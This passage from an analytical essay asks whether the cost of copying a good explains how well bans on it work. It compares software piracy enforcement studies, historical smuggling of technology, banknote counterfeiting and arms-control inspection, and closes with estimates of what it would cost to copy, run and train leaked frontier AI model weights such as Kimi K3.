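Piracy rates differ widely between countries. China's rate was 82% in 2007, according to BSA and IDC, while North America's was 19% in 2013, according to eWeek's *Unlicensed Software Least Prevalent in North America*. Emerging economies, where unlicensed software is most common, had a growing majority of the world's PCs. If the rate is 20% in rich countries and 65% in poorer ones, and the poorer countries' share of all installed software grows from 40% to 50%, the worldwide rate rises from 38% to 42.5% without anybody changing their behaviour. The worldwide increase between 2007 and 2013 may have been due more to changes in who owned computers than to how well the law worked.

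BSA also changed what it counted. The 2007 study left out software sold as a service, which customers use over the internet, but the 2017 study included services that could replace an installed program. Few people can use such services without paying, so including them tends to lower the rate. If 40 of 100 programs in an office are unlicensed and the office adds ten paid online services, its rate falls from 40% to 36% even though it still has 40 unlicensed programs.

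The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress, reviewed estimates of this kind in *Intellectual Property* (2010). The report called BSA's survey data enviable but said experts had concerns about how BSA extended the results to countries it had not surveyed. The experts also objected to BSA's estimate that American companies had lost $9 billion in 2008, because it assumed that every unlicensed copy replaced a sale. According to GAO, that assumption holds only if the fake is nearly identical to the real product and the buyer pays full price, believing it is genuine. Someone who knowingly downloads a free copy neither pays full price nor believes the copy is genuine.

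GAO also described Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel's survey of American university students, in which every five music downloads replaced about one purchase. If the same were true of software, the $9 billion loss would be $1.8 billion. Some piracy may help the seller, because people who learn to use a pirated program may later buy it to avoid learning another. GAO nevertheless concluded from research on particular industries that piracy was a sizeable problem.

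This criticism applies to the money figures much more than to the unlicensed rate, which does not depend on what pirates would otherwise have bought. The rate is a reasonable guide to large differences between countries, but it is too uncertain to show whether a particular law or court case reduced piracy by a few percentage points.

### Why one broken copy is enough

Software companies have tried to make copying harder since the early days of personal computers. A protected program checks for something that an unauthorised copy should lack, such as a physical mark on the original disk, a small device plugged into the computer, a serial number, or approval from the company's server. If the check fails, the program won't run.

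Copy protection is weak because the program runs on a machine its user controls. A skilled programmer, known as a cracker, can watch the program's instructions as the computer carries them out, find the copy-protection check, and alter the program so that it continues whatever the result. This may take months, but only one person has to do it. Anyone can then copy the cracked program as easily as any other file.

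As with leaks, a crack becomes likely when enough people try. If 5,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of cracking a program, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. Biddle and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who studied file-sharing networks, distinguished between protection that fails everywhere once someone breaks it and protection that an attacker has to break separately on each machine. The second kind is stronger, but a user who breaks it on one machine can still share the unprotected result.

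Copy protection can still be valuable if it only delays piracy. Volckmann (2024), in *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, estimated that a game lost about a fifth of its revenue if crackers broke its protection in the first week, but almost none if they took about twelve weeks. Games sell mostly in their first weeks, so protection that lasts three months prevents most of the loss. The same protection would be worth much less for an accounting program that sells steadily for ten years.

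### Warnings, lawsuits and closures

Most good studies of enforcement cover music and film, so their results are only a rough guide to software. Songs and films are just as easy to copy, but people use them differently. Someone who cannot find a film can watch another, while a company may depend on one accounting program for years.

France's 2009 anti-piracy law, known as HADOPI after the agency that enforced it, gave people caught sharing files two warnings. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend their internet access for up to a month. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared the four largest record labels' sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. Sales in France and the other countries followed similar trends before the law. Afterwards,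 French sales were 22–25% higher than expected from sales in the other countries.

The increase began in the spring of 2009, when parliament was debating the law and French internet searches for it surged. The agency sent its first warnings about eighteen months later and had punished nobody by May 2011, when the study's data ended. French users were evidently responding to publicity and the fear of being caught, or perhaps to confusion about whether the law was already in force. The agency's public education campaign may also have contributed, but it can't have started the increase, which began before the agency existed.

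Danaher and colleagues argued that if the law was responsible, sales should have risen most for the most pirated kinds of music. They estimated a 30% rise for these and 7% for the least pirated. This fits their prediction but gives it only limited support, because under the study's cautious statistical test, the 30% rise could easily have been chance. The study also measured sales rather than piracy, and only about a fifth of French music sales were digital at the time. Techdirt's *Study* describes later research by Savelkoul, who also found that the law increased sales, but the effect faded over time except for bigger artists.

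The effect faded sooner in Sweden, where a law that took effect in April 2009 suddenly increased the risk of being caught and punished for file sharing. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% during the first six months. Both effects then disappeared almost completely, probably because the authorities rarely enforced the law. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

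Authorities can also shut down sites that supply pirated copies. In June 2011, police closed kino.to, a popular German site for streaming pirated films and television. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015) used individual Germans' browsing records to track what the site's visitors did next. Their use of pirate sites fell by about 30% over the following four weeks, but their use of legal sites rose by only about 2.5%. New pirate sites soon appeared and the market recovered. It was more fragmented than before, so police no longer had one dominant site to close.

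British courts ordered internet providers to block their customers' access to pirate sites, which stayed online. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares heavy users of the blocked sites with people who used them little or not at all, across three rounds of blocking. When the courts blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites or got around the block, and did not use legal sites more. After the courts blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and visited legal subscription sites 7–12% more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar effects.

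The difference makes sense if pirates vary in how much trouble they will go to. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, finding an alternative was easy. When dozens of sites were blocked at once, some people decided that a subscription was less trouble than another search. In Becker and colleagues' model of illegal markets, that extra effort is a cost to users, even though pirated films were still free.

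Italy has taken blocking much further. Its Piracy Shield system blocks illegal sites rapidly, and the authorities blocked more than 100,000 in a year (Pekic 2026, *Italy*). In a survey for FAPAV, an Italian anti-piracy association, 37% of the population admitted to film or television piracy in 2025, and the number of people admitting to it had fallen by 7% since 2023. The survey has no comparison group, and greater fear of punishment may have made people less willing to admit to piracy. Even if the whole decline is real, it is small for such a large effort.

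### When the file is no longer the whole product

Software companies can also sell something that a copied file does not contain. In the 1990s, anyone who copied a program's disk had everything the buyer had, apart from the manual and telephone support. Since then, companies have moved more of what customers pay for onto their own servers.

A subscription alone does not prevent piracy. If a program runs entirely on the customer's computer and contacts the seller once a month to confirm payment, a cracker can remove that check like any other. Adobe began selling its design programs mainly by subscription in 2013, but people still pirate them. However, with a subscription, a customer who needs one of these programs for a month no longer has to pay hundreds of dollars for a permanent licence.

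Online accounts make a pirated copy less useful. Someone with a cracked program may miss security updates, shared files or the chance to play against other people. eWeek reports that users in BSA's 2013 survey gave the threat of malicious code as their main reason for avoiding unlicensed software. A legal account removes that worry and provides the updates.

Sellers get the strongest protection by running the software on their own servers. An online accounting service, for example, keeps its main program and the customer's records on its own machines and sends only the results to the customer's browser, so copying what reaches the browser doesn't give anyone a working service. The seller can also close an account or notice that fifty people are using the same password. Providers of hosted AI models have the same kind of control.

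A determined group can sometimes rebuild the missing part. Volunteers have created unofficial servers for *World of Warcraft*, an online game, by working out how the publisher's servers respond to players' computers. This is far more work than copying a file, and the volunteers then have to pay to run the servers, which the police can look for. In effect, the publisher has replaced a good that is nearly free to copy with one that has a substantial first-copy cost and a running cost.

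### How much of the decline does this explain?

The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) tracks visits to pirate websites. Visits for film, music and television fell by 20% in 2018, 6% in 2019 and 34% in 2020, or about half in total, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. Piracy then rose until the end of 2021 and levelled off, according to *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman, 2024). In 2023 it was still about half its 2017 level, and music piracy was down to about a quarter.

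Music piracy most likely fell because cheap subscriptions gave listeners a huge, searchable catalogue. Server-based products cannot explain the fall, because a copied song is still complete. Listeners could also still get free copies, since almost half of the visits to music piracy sites in 2023 were for "ripping", which means saving a permanent copy from a streaming service. By 2025, 23.0% of EU internet users paid for music streaming and 32.7% for film, series or sports streaming, according to The Brussels Times' *Streaming surged to Europe's top pick* (2026).

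Bornas Cayuela and colleagues also found less film and television piracy where legal services were plentiful or people knew about them. This correlation doesn't prove that the legal services caused the difference, but it is consistent with the British blocking study, in which people turned to subscriptions once piracy became inconvenient. Convenience may have limits, since Bornas Cayuela and colleagues suggest that people in rich countries who already pay for music, films and television may be reluctant to add another subscription for live sport.

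Software piracy may not have declined. Visits to software piracy sites in the EU rose by about 6% in 2023, to 0.9 per internet user per month. All of the growth came from phones and tablets, which BSA's survey leaves out, while visits from desktops fell. The move to online services may have reduced piracy on desktops, where companies do most of their work, but people may also have just switched to their phones. Some of the decline in BSA's rate after 2013 probably reflects the growth of services that are hard to pirate. That growth would reduce the unlicensed share of all software without necessarily reducing the number of pirated programs.

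Price probably matters too, since unlicensed software is most common in poorer countries, where a program costs more relative to wages. Bornas Cayuela and colleagues found more software piracy in EU countries with greater income inequality. But poorer countries also often enforce copyright less strictly, and BSA's figures cannot separate the two causes.

*Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) reports that visits to pirate sites of all kinds, including those for software and publications, fell from 10.2 per internet user per month in 2023 to 9.2 in 2024. These figures exclude viewing through illegal television subscriptions, which deliver channels over the internet through an app or a box. Visits to sites that sell these subscriptions rose by 10% in 2023, so some of the apparent decline may reflect people moving to a form of piracy that EUIPO can't measure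 well.

Enforcement has worked mainly on people who were already close to paying, such as French listeners who would spend a euro on a song to avoid a warning letter, or British viewers who got tired of looking for a working site. No study found that enforcement removed the copies already in circulation. In Sweden, the files were still available to share when people realised that the authorities were unlikely to punish them.

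## Does copy cost still explain the outcomes once other differences are counted?

Copy cost explains why Swedish file sharing recovered as soon as people stopped fearing punishment. It does not explain why the United States largely gave up controlling encryption while governments still enforce copyright, since encryption software and copyrighted files both cost almost nothing to copy. The four goods also differ in many other ways.

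| | Narcotics | Fissile material | Encryption software | Pirated software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Properties** | | | | |
| First-copy cost | low | very high | moderate | often high |
| Copy cost | low | high without a plant, modest with one | near zero | near zero |
| Running cost | almost none | high, since a bomb also needs design and engineering | low | low |
| Use destroys it | yes | not in stored weapons | no | no |
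| Number of users | millions | nine nuclear-armed states | few in 1990, most internet users later | millions |
| Lawful demand | small, mainly medical | moderate, mainly for reactors | large from the mid-1990s | large, for licensed copies |
| Ease of detecting breaches | moderate | high at declared sites, low at small hidden plants | low for individuals, high for companies | low for individuals, high for large sites |
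| State support for the ban | almost universal | almost universal | mainly the United States, which was divided | wide in law, uneven in practice |
| **Results** | | | | |
| Cost of getting around the ban | much higher | much higher | higher for ordinary customers | slightly higher |
| Amount of use | lower | much lower | lower until about 2000 | slightly lower at times |
| Number of holders | not limited | very limited | not limited | not limited |
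| Delay | months or years | years or decades | probably several years | weeks or months |
| Control regained after a leak | rarely, because new supplies arrive | sometimes | no | no |

Four cases cannot show which of eight properties matters. If each property were either high or low, there would be 256 possible combinations, and the table contains four. Fissile material is the only good that stayed in few hands, but it is also the only one with a high copy cost, a high running cost and few potential users, so any of these could be the reason. If an analyst gave each property a numerical weight, infinitely many sets of weights would generally reproduce all four results exactly.

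The properties also affect one another. An expensive first copy tends to mean few producers, which makes breaches easier to detect, and governments may support a ban more readily if they can see it working. Comparing only goods that are equally easy to detect would therefore hide part of the effect of cost, while ignoring detection would overstate it.

Encryption and pirated software come closest to a matched pair, because they have similar copy costs and similar users. But the companies that made encryption software wanted to end the export controls, while the companies whose programs people pirate want to keep copyright. This difference probably explains why copyright survived and the export controls mostly didn't.

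### Machines that Britain could not keep

Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 to stop machinery and skilled workers from leaving Britain (Jeremy, 1973, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*). During the Napoleonic wars, anyone recruiting workers for a foreign employer risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. Exporters of machinery risked a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the machine. Workers who emigrated could lose their nationality and property.

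The machines were expensive to copy. In the early nineteenth century, a lace machine cost between £200 and £1,000, more than most artisans could afford. Copy cost therefore predicts that the ban would work fairly well. But in *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concludes from government records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

Smugglers took machines apart, hid them among other goods or described them falsely. Fishing boats carried some across the Channel. Officials at the docks could not easily tell a skilled artisan from an unskilled labourer. About 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers are known to have settled in France between 1710 and 1800. One of them, John Holker, introduced two new spinning machines there and advised the French government for more than 25 years.

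Jeremy uses a failure in Philadelphia to argue that a new technology at first needed a mechanic who understood it, so a smuggled machine was not always enough. In 1783 a spinning mule, an advanced machine for making yarn, arrived there from England. Joseph Hague had already built a simpler spinning machine in the city, but he could not assemble the mule.

British experts disagreed about what foreigners needed to copy the new textile machines. In evidence to parliamentary committees in 1824 and 1825, London engineers led by Henry Maudslay said that the French could work from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and elsewhere thought they would need a full-size machine. Jeremy suggests that Maudslay overestimated foreign workshops because he was used to his own precision tools, which those workshops did not yet have.

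Skills could take even longer to copy. From 1820 the French ironmaster Georges Dufaud brought about fifty British workers to his ironworks and planned to train French workers alongside them. Several years later, he told a government inquiry that the French workers still wasted more fuel and iron. He expected their children to be as good as the English, because they would learn the work while growing up.

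Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824. It still required licences to export many machines, but officials refused only about 10% of the 2,098 applications they received between 1825 and 1843, when Parliament abolished the controls. Textile manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors, but machine-makers wanted to sell them abroad. By 1843, French and American workshops were making more of their own machines.

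The high copy cost probably slowed the spread of British machinery but did not prevent it. A spinning machine differs from plutonium in that a mechanic can take it apart and learn to build another, so its copy cost fell as foreign workshops gained experience.

### Silkworms, tea and rubber

Living things reproduce, so a country that obtains a few eggs or seeds may never need any more. Chinese producers guarded the secrets of silk-making, and in later legends a princess smuggles silkworm eggs to Khotan, a kingdom in Central Asia, and monks bring eggs to the Byzantine emperor Justinian. The American Historical Association (2024) describes these legends as "not rooted in historical reality", so they are weak evidence of how well China enforced any ban.

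Wu (2023), in *Mapping Byzantine Sericulture in the Global Transfer of Technology*, estimates that silkworms reached Khotan from China between the second century BCE and the third century CE. They reached Constantinople, the Byzantine capital, in the mid-sixth century. But there is no solid evidence of established silk farming in the Byzantine Empire before the eleventh century. The empire relied heavily on imported raw silk until at least the tenth century.

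Wu suggests that the delay was partly due to the method that came with the eggs. Chinese producers usually killed the insect inside its cocoon, which let them unwind the silk as a continuous thread. Producers in Khotan let the moth break out, so workers had to spin the damaged silk into a rougher yarn. The Byzantines adopted this more laborious method. They could breed silkworms cheaply, but they lacked the technique that made Chinese silk so good.

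The East India Company wanted Chinese plants and knowledge too. In 1848 it sent Robert Fortune, a Scottish botanist, into parts of China closed to foreigners. *The history of tea* (Butterworth, 2015) reports that he wore Chinese clothes, learned that green and black tea come from the same plant, and shipped 20,000 tea plants in airtight glass cases. By 1890, India supplied 90% of the tea sold in Britain.

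It is unclear how much of that success depended on Fortune's plants, because tea also grew wild in Assam, in north-east India. Butterworth considers Assam a far more important source. Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh's *Camellia sinensis (L.) Kuntze var. assamica (Masters) Kitamura* reports that Indian growers mainly used Chinese forms of the plant, which Fortune introduced. Both could be partly right, since planters in Assam could grow Chinese tea. If the native plants were enough, even a perfect Chinese ban on exporting tea plants would not have protected China's market.

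Rubber is better evidence of what happens after a crop is transferred than of whether a ban can prevent the transfer. In 1876 the British explorer Henry Wickham took 70,000 rubber seeds from Brazil to Kew Gardens in London, which sent nearly 2,000 seedlings to Sri Lanka. Oxford University Herbaria's *Hevea brasiliensis (Willd. ex A.Juss.) Müll.Arg. (Euphorbiaceae)* reports that by 1912, British-controlled plantations in South-East Asia could produce rubber more cheaply than the Amazon. The University of Edinburgh's *Bio-Pirate! Henry Wickham’s Audacious Brazilian Rubber Removal* (2013) explains that Brazilian law did not stop Wickham from exporting the seeds, although he may have misdescribed them.

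Once rubber trees were growing in Asia, Brazil could not undo the loss by banning exports. But the plantations took 36 years to produce rubber more cheaply than the Amazon. Copy cost measures the expense of producing another unit but not the time required, which can be many years for a tree.

### Forged money and illegal images

A home printer can copy the picture on a banknote for very little, but counterfeit euros are rare. Authorities withdrew about 444,000 in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, according to the European Central Bank press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). These figures exclude undetected counterfeits.

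The cheapest copies of banknotes are often useless. *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*, from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, reports that many of the 67,963 counterfeits found in Germany in 2025 were easy to recognise. Some had "MovieMoney" printed on them and imitated no security features. A forger needs a note that somebody will accept, which costs much more to make than a picture of one. Central banks have therefore used the design of banknotes to raise their copy cost. They also benefit because a forger has to hand the note to someone who may check it, whereas a pirated program only has to work for the person who copied it.

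Images of child sexual abuse are different because any copy is as usable as the original. Many governments ban both possessing and distributing them, and they have no lawful customers who might campaign against the ban. Online services can compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images, then remove matches and report the users. This makes open distribution on large services riskier.

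Digital fingerprints do not identify newly made images, and services cannot check files that people keep on their own devices or exchange in encrypted messages. Because offenders hide what they have, nobody knows how far the ban has reduced the total. The ban has made distribution harder, but copies remain and can reappear years after the abuse.

### Secrets that lasted

James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, but Diffie and Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and American researchers published a method like Cocks's soon afterwards. The secrecy delayed public knowledge of the idea by only about six years because other people could work it out.

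Far more people knew that Britain had read German ciphers during the Second World War. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, near the end of the war, but the British public did not learn the full significance of their work until 1974. If each person had a one in 250,000 chance of exposing the secret each year, which is Grimes's lowest estimate, the chance that 10,000 people would keep it for 29 years is about 31%. At his highest estimate, the chance is almost zero.

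The secret did reach the Soviet Union during the war through John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked at Bletchley Park. Soviet intelligence had no reason to publish it. The secret therefore stayed out of public view for decades, even though anyone who knew it could repeat it in a few minutes.

### Can inspectors tell what a good is for?

Research on arms control offers a rival explanation, which emphasises how easily inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and industries use it. A government can often check compliance from a distance if the uses look different, but needs closer inspections if they look the same. Other governments are more likely to allow these inspections when the technology is separate from their other military and commercial secrets.

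Rockets and satellites are both very expensive, so they illustrate less about copy cost than about whether military technology can be told apart from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, and the Soviet government refused the inspections that American negotiators wanted. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets used well-known launch sites. The two governments could then limit missiles without inspecting them, although improved relations and surveillance satellites also helped.

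Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also disable it. By then, armies and businesses used satellites for so many purposes that American officials feared inspections would reveal too much. Both technologies had a high copy cost, so copy cost cannot explain why negotiators succeeded with only one of them.

The same reasoning explains some bans unrelated to arms. British officials could not pick out a skilled worker among a ship's passengers by sight, and Wickham could describe rubber seeds as botanical specimens. By contrast, a shopkeeper can recognise many forged banknotes. The explanation works less well for drugs. Chemists can easily identify heroin, but this does not help the police find it among the legal goods crossing a border.

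### What else would inspectors learn?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but not enough to help an enemy defeat it. Their model has one state that may secretly arm and another that wants to stop it. Ignoring the lower value that people place on future gains, a deal that relies only on outside surveillance can hold if

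[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and k is its cost. τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that the two states gain from the deal compared with having no deal. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than without either the weapons or the deal. The left side is the largest penalty the cheating state can expect, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

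Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. The right side is then 2 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the deal can hold only if τ, the chance of detection, is at least one in nine, or about 11%. Spies and satellites with a 5% chance of detecting an attempt would not be enough, but inspectors with a 20% chance would be. If the inspectors also learned where the inspected state's defences were weak, however, the other state might do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

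Coe and Vaynman apply this reasoning to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. As a result, other governments could not be sure that its weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but Britain resisted the inspections that a broader agreement would have required.

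The theory may also help explain why Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025. Inspectors who found its enriched uranium could reveal where to attack next. Iran may have other reasons, such as wanting something to bargain with. Copy cost does not explain the change, because the bombing did not make uranium any easier to copy.

A similar problem can arise when a government enforces a ban on its own citizens, a case Coe and Vaynman do not address. Searching every computer for illegal files would expose everything else on it.

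### How much do people want it?

Strong demand can defeat a ban by leading people to campaign against it or to evade it. People who want a good for lawful purposes can campaign to change the law, as banks and software companies did with encryption, whereas people who want heroin usually have to smuggle it or buy it from a smuggler.

Demand explains the timing of some changes better than copy cost does. This was true of encryption, and British machine-makers also gained more from exporting as foreign industries grew. Similarly, Kemp thinks nuclear weapons remain rare because most governments do not want them enough to accept the political consequences.

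Explaining failed bans by strong demand is circular if the failures are the only evidence of that demand, because no case could then count against the explanation. A fair test needs separate evidence of demand, such as how much people were willing to pay before the ban failed. Banknotes are a difficult case for this explanation, because plenty of people would like free money but few counterfeits are in circulation.

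The following table gives a rough prediction from each explanation. A dash means that it makes no clear prediction.

| Case | Copy cost | Ease of telling uses apart | Risk from inspections | Demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | partial control | fairly strong control | – | weak control | higher prices, but continuing supply |
| Fissile material | strong control | control with close inspections | control if inspections seem safe | strong control, because few states want bombs | nine nuclear-armed states |
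| Encryption | weak control | weak control | weak control, because checking messages exposes them | control until lawful demand grows | several years' delay, then retreat |
| Pirated software | weak control | weak control | weak control of private computers | weak control | continuing piracy |
| British machines and workers | strong control | weak control | – | weak control | gradual spread, then repeal |
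| Silkworms, tea and rubber | permanent loss after a transfer | weak control | – | weak control | permanent loss, often after long delays |
| Banknotes | strong control of convincing fakes | strong control | – | weak control | few detected counterfeits |
| Child sexual abuse images | weak control | control of known images | weak control of private messages | some control, because there is no lawful demand | less open distribution, but surviving copies |
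| GCHQ and Bletchley Park | weak control | – | – | weak control of wartime secrets | decades of secrecy |

None of the explanations fits every case. How easily uses can be told apart explains the outcomes for British machinery and known abuse images better than copy cost does, but it explains the outcome for narcotics less well. The outcomes for the secrets depended mainly on who knew them and whether anyone else could discover the same thing.

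### Control after a leak

Copy cost may be a better guide to whether anyone can regain control after a leak than to whether a leak happens. British machines leaked abroad despite their high copy cost, while thousands of people kept the secret of Bletchley Park. Leaks seem to depend more on how many people hold the technology, how loyal they are and how much outsiders value it.

Regaining control of a technology after it spreads depends more directly on copying, because one surviving copy of a program can replace all the deleted ones, while plutonium cannot be replaced this way. Governments did not regain control of PGP, pirated programs or widely shared abuse images. Brazil could not recover its position in rubber either, although rubber trees took much longer to multiply than software takes to copy. By contrast, banks can remove counterfeit notes from circulation, and Libya gave up its centrifuge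 programme.

British textile machinery fits the pattern less well, because it had a high copy cost but Britain never regained control. The important loss was partly one of knowledge, which mechanics could pass on, but counting every permanent loss as a loss of knowledge would make the copy-cost explanation impossible to disprove. It is safer to conclude that a high copy cost makes regaining control possible but does not guarantee it. Iran's uranium is another reason for caution, because inspectors still have not found the missing material even though it cannot multiply.

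Passwords are an exception in the other direction, because a stolen password costs nothing to copy but its owner can make every copy useless by changing it. The claim therefore applies only to things that keep working without their original owner's cooperation.

With that restriction, one clear counterexample would be a useful program that thousands of unconnected people had copied, but that a government then almost eliminated for many years. It would not count if people had switched to something better. The claim would also be wrong if goods with a high copy cost were as hard to recover as files, after allowing for differences in their value and number of holders. Copy cost might also predict leaks as accurately as it predicts recovery, but testing that would require a much larger set of cases, including leaks that authorities contained so quickly that few people heard of them.

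## What does it cost to train, copy and run a frontier model?

An AI model's leaked weights should be as hard to recover as a pirated program. But an advanced model costs far more to create and run than most programs. One example is Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which began offering access to the model on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27.

### Copying the file

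Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Most of them take up 4 bits each. If all of them did, the file would be 1.4 terabytes. The real file is somewhat larger because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Thunder Compute, which rents out AI chips, says the model occupies about 1.56 terabytes of memory.

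At one gigabit per second, transferring 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours, and 1.56 terabytes about three and a half. If a two-terabyte drive costs $200, storing the larger file costs about $156. If everyone who had the file passed on one copy every three and a half hours, 1,000 people would have it within a day and a half.

### Running a copy

K3 handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of a model's parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. Including the parts it always uses, 104 billion parameters are active for each token, less than 4% of the total. This greatly reduces calculation, but the next token may need different experts, so a fast system has to keep the whole model in memory.

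A user could leave the file on an ordinary computer's drive and load only the active parameters for each token. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 52 gigabytes. A drive that reads five gigabytes per second would need about ten seconds per token, so a 2,000-token answer would take nearly six hours. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would speed this up, but K3 also generates reasoning tokens before it answers, which would lengthen the wait.

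For normal use, Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators (specialised AI chips). Northflank, a cloud company, notes that Moonshot has not published a minimum. Eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the whole model, and Dell lists a server with B300 chips as compatible with K3. Such a server could serve far fewer users at once than the recommended cluster.

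AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the research group Epoch AI. At $40,000 each, eight chips would cost $320,000 and 64 would cost about $2.6 million. The owner also needs networking, cooling and a building. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, or $38,000 per kilowatt. If each chip and its supporting equipment use two kilowatts, 64 chips would cost about $4.9 million up front at that rate, plus about $115,000 a year to operate.

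Most users don't pay for any of this, because they can use a hosted version of K3. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens a customer sends and $15 per million tokens the model generates. A question with 10,000 tokens of background and a 2,000-token answer costs six cents. The price of the cluster would cover about 80 million such questions.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing the weights would let Moonshot use computing capacity that other companies had already built.

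### What training costs

Developers rarely publish the cost of training a particular model, and NVIDIA lists the amount of text used to train K3 as undisclosed. A rough estimate is still possible, because training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token of training data. Suppose Moonshot used 40 trillion tokens. The training compute would be

6 × 104 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 calculations

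If each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations per second, the training run would take about 17 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $35 million. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and it leaves out staff, data, post-training and the experiments that came before the final run.

The leading American developers spend much more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly total covers research, training and serving customers, so it is not the cost of one model. But if a tenth of it went to a single training run, that run would cost about $1 billion.

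The following table compares the rough costs for K3 with the closest examples among the other goods.

| Activity | Rough cost for K3 | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | $35 million for the final run, plus research | building an enrichment plant |
| Copying the weights | a few hours and about $156 of storage | copying a pirated program |
| Running a private copy | $320,000 for eight chips, or $4.9 million for the recommended cluster | running an unofficial server for an online game |
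| Using a hosted copy | six cents for a long question | paying for an online service |

If a model leaked, thousands of people could therefore have the file within days, but only those who owned or rented enough chips could run it at a useful speed. Any one of these operators could then offer it to the public, so the cost of running the model limits the number of users much less than the number of independent operators.

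The chips are also a smaller obstacle than the one Khan's customers faced, who struggled for years to turn centrifuge blueprints into working plants. A company with K3's weights can rent standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot also published some of the software it uses to run the model. Operating K3 still takes skilled engineers, but they don't have to work out how to do it from scratch.

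### How fast the cost falls

The cost of running a model is a temporary barrier. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score over the past three years, using five standard tests (benchmarks) covering mathematics, science and games such as chess.

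One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched it for $0.0004 per question. The cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

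*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Both estimates rely on prices, which also depend on how much profit or loss a company accepts. By either estimate, a given level of ability becomes much cheaper within a year.

Much of the 13-fold annual decline comes from newer models that reach the same score with less computation, so the cost of running K3 itself should fall more slowly. Someone with a leaked file benefits mainly from cheaper hardware and better software for running it. Roodman and Bye report that AI has become cheaper six times as fast as computing power has. If that ratio compares compound rates, computing power becomes about 35% cheaper each year. At that rate, a $4.9 million cluster would still cost about $1.4 million after three years.

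A smaller model with K3's abilities will probably appear well before then. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less on several general benchmarks. If that continues, keeping one file secret will delay cheap access to its abilities only until somebody trains a more efficient model. (The same trend makes rules based on training compute harder to maintain.)

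### How far behind are open models?

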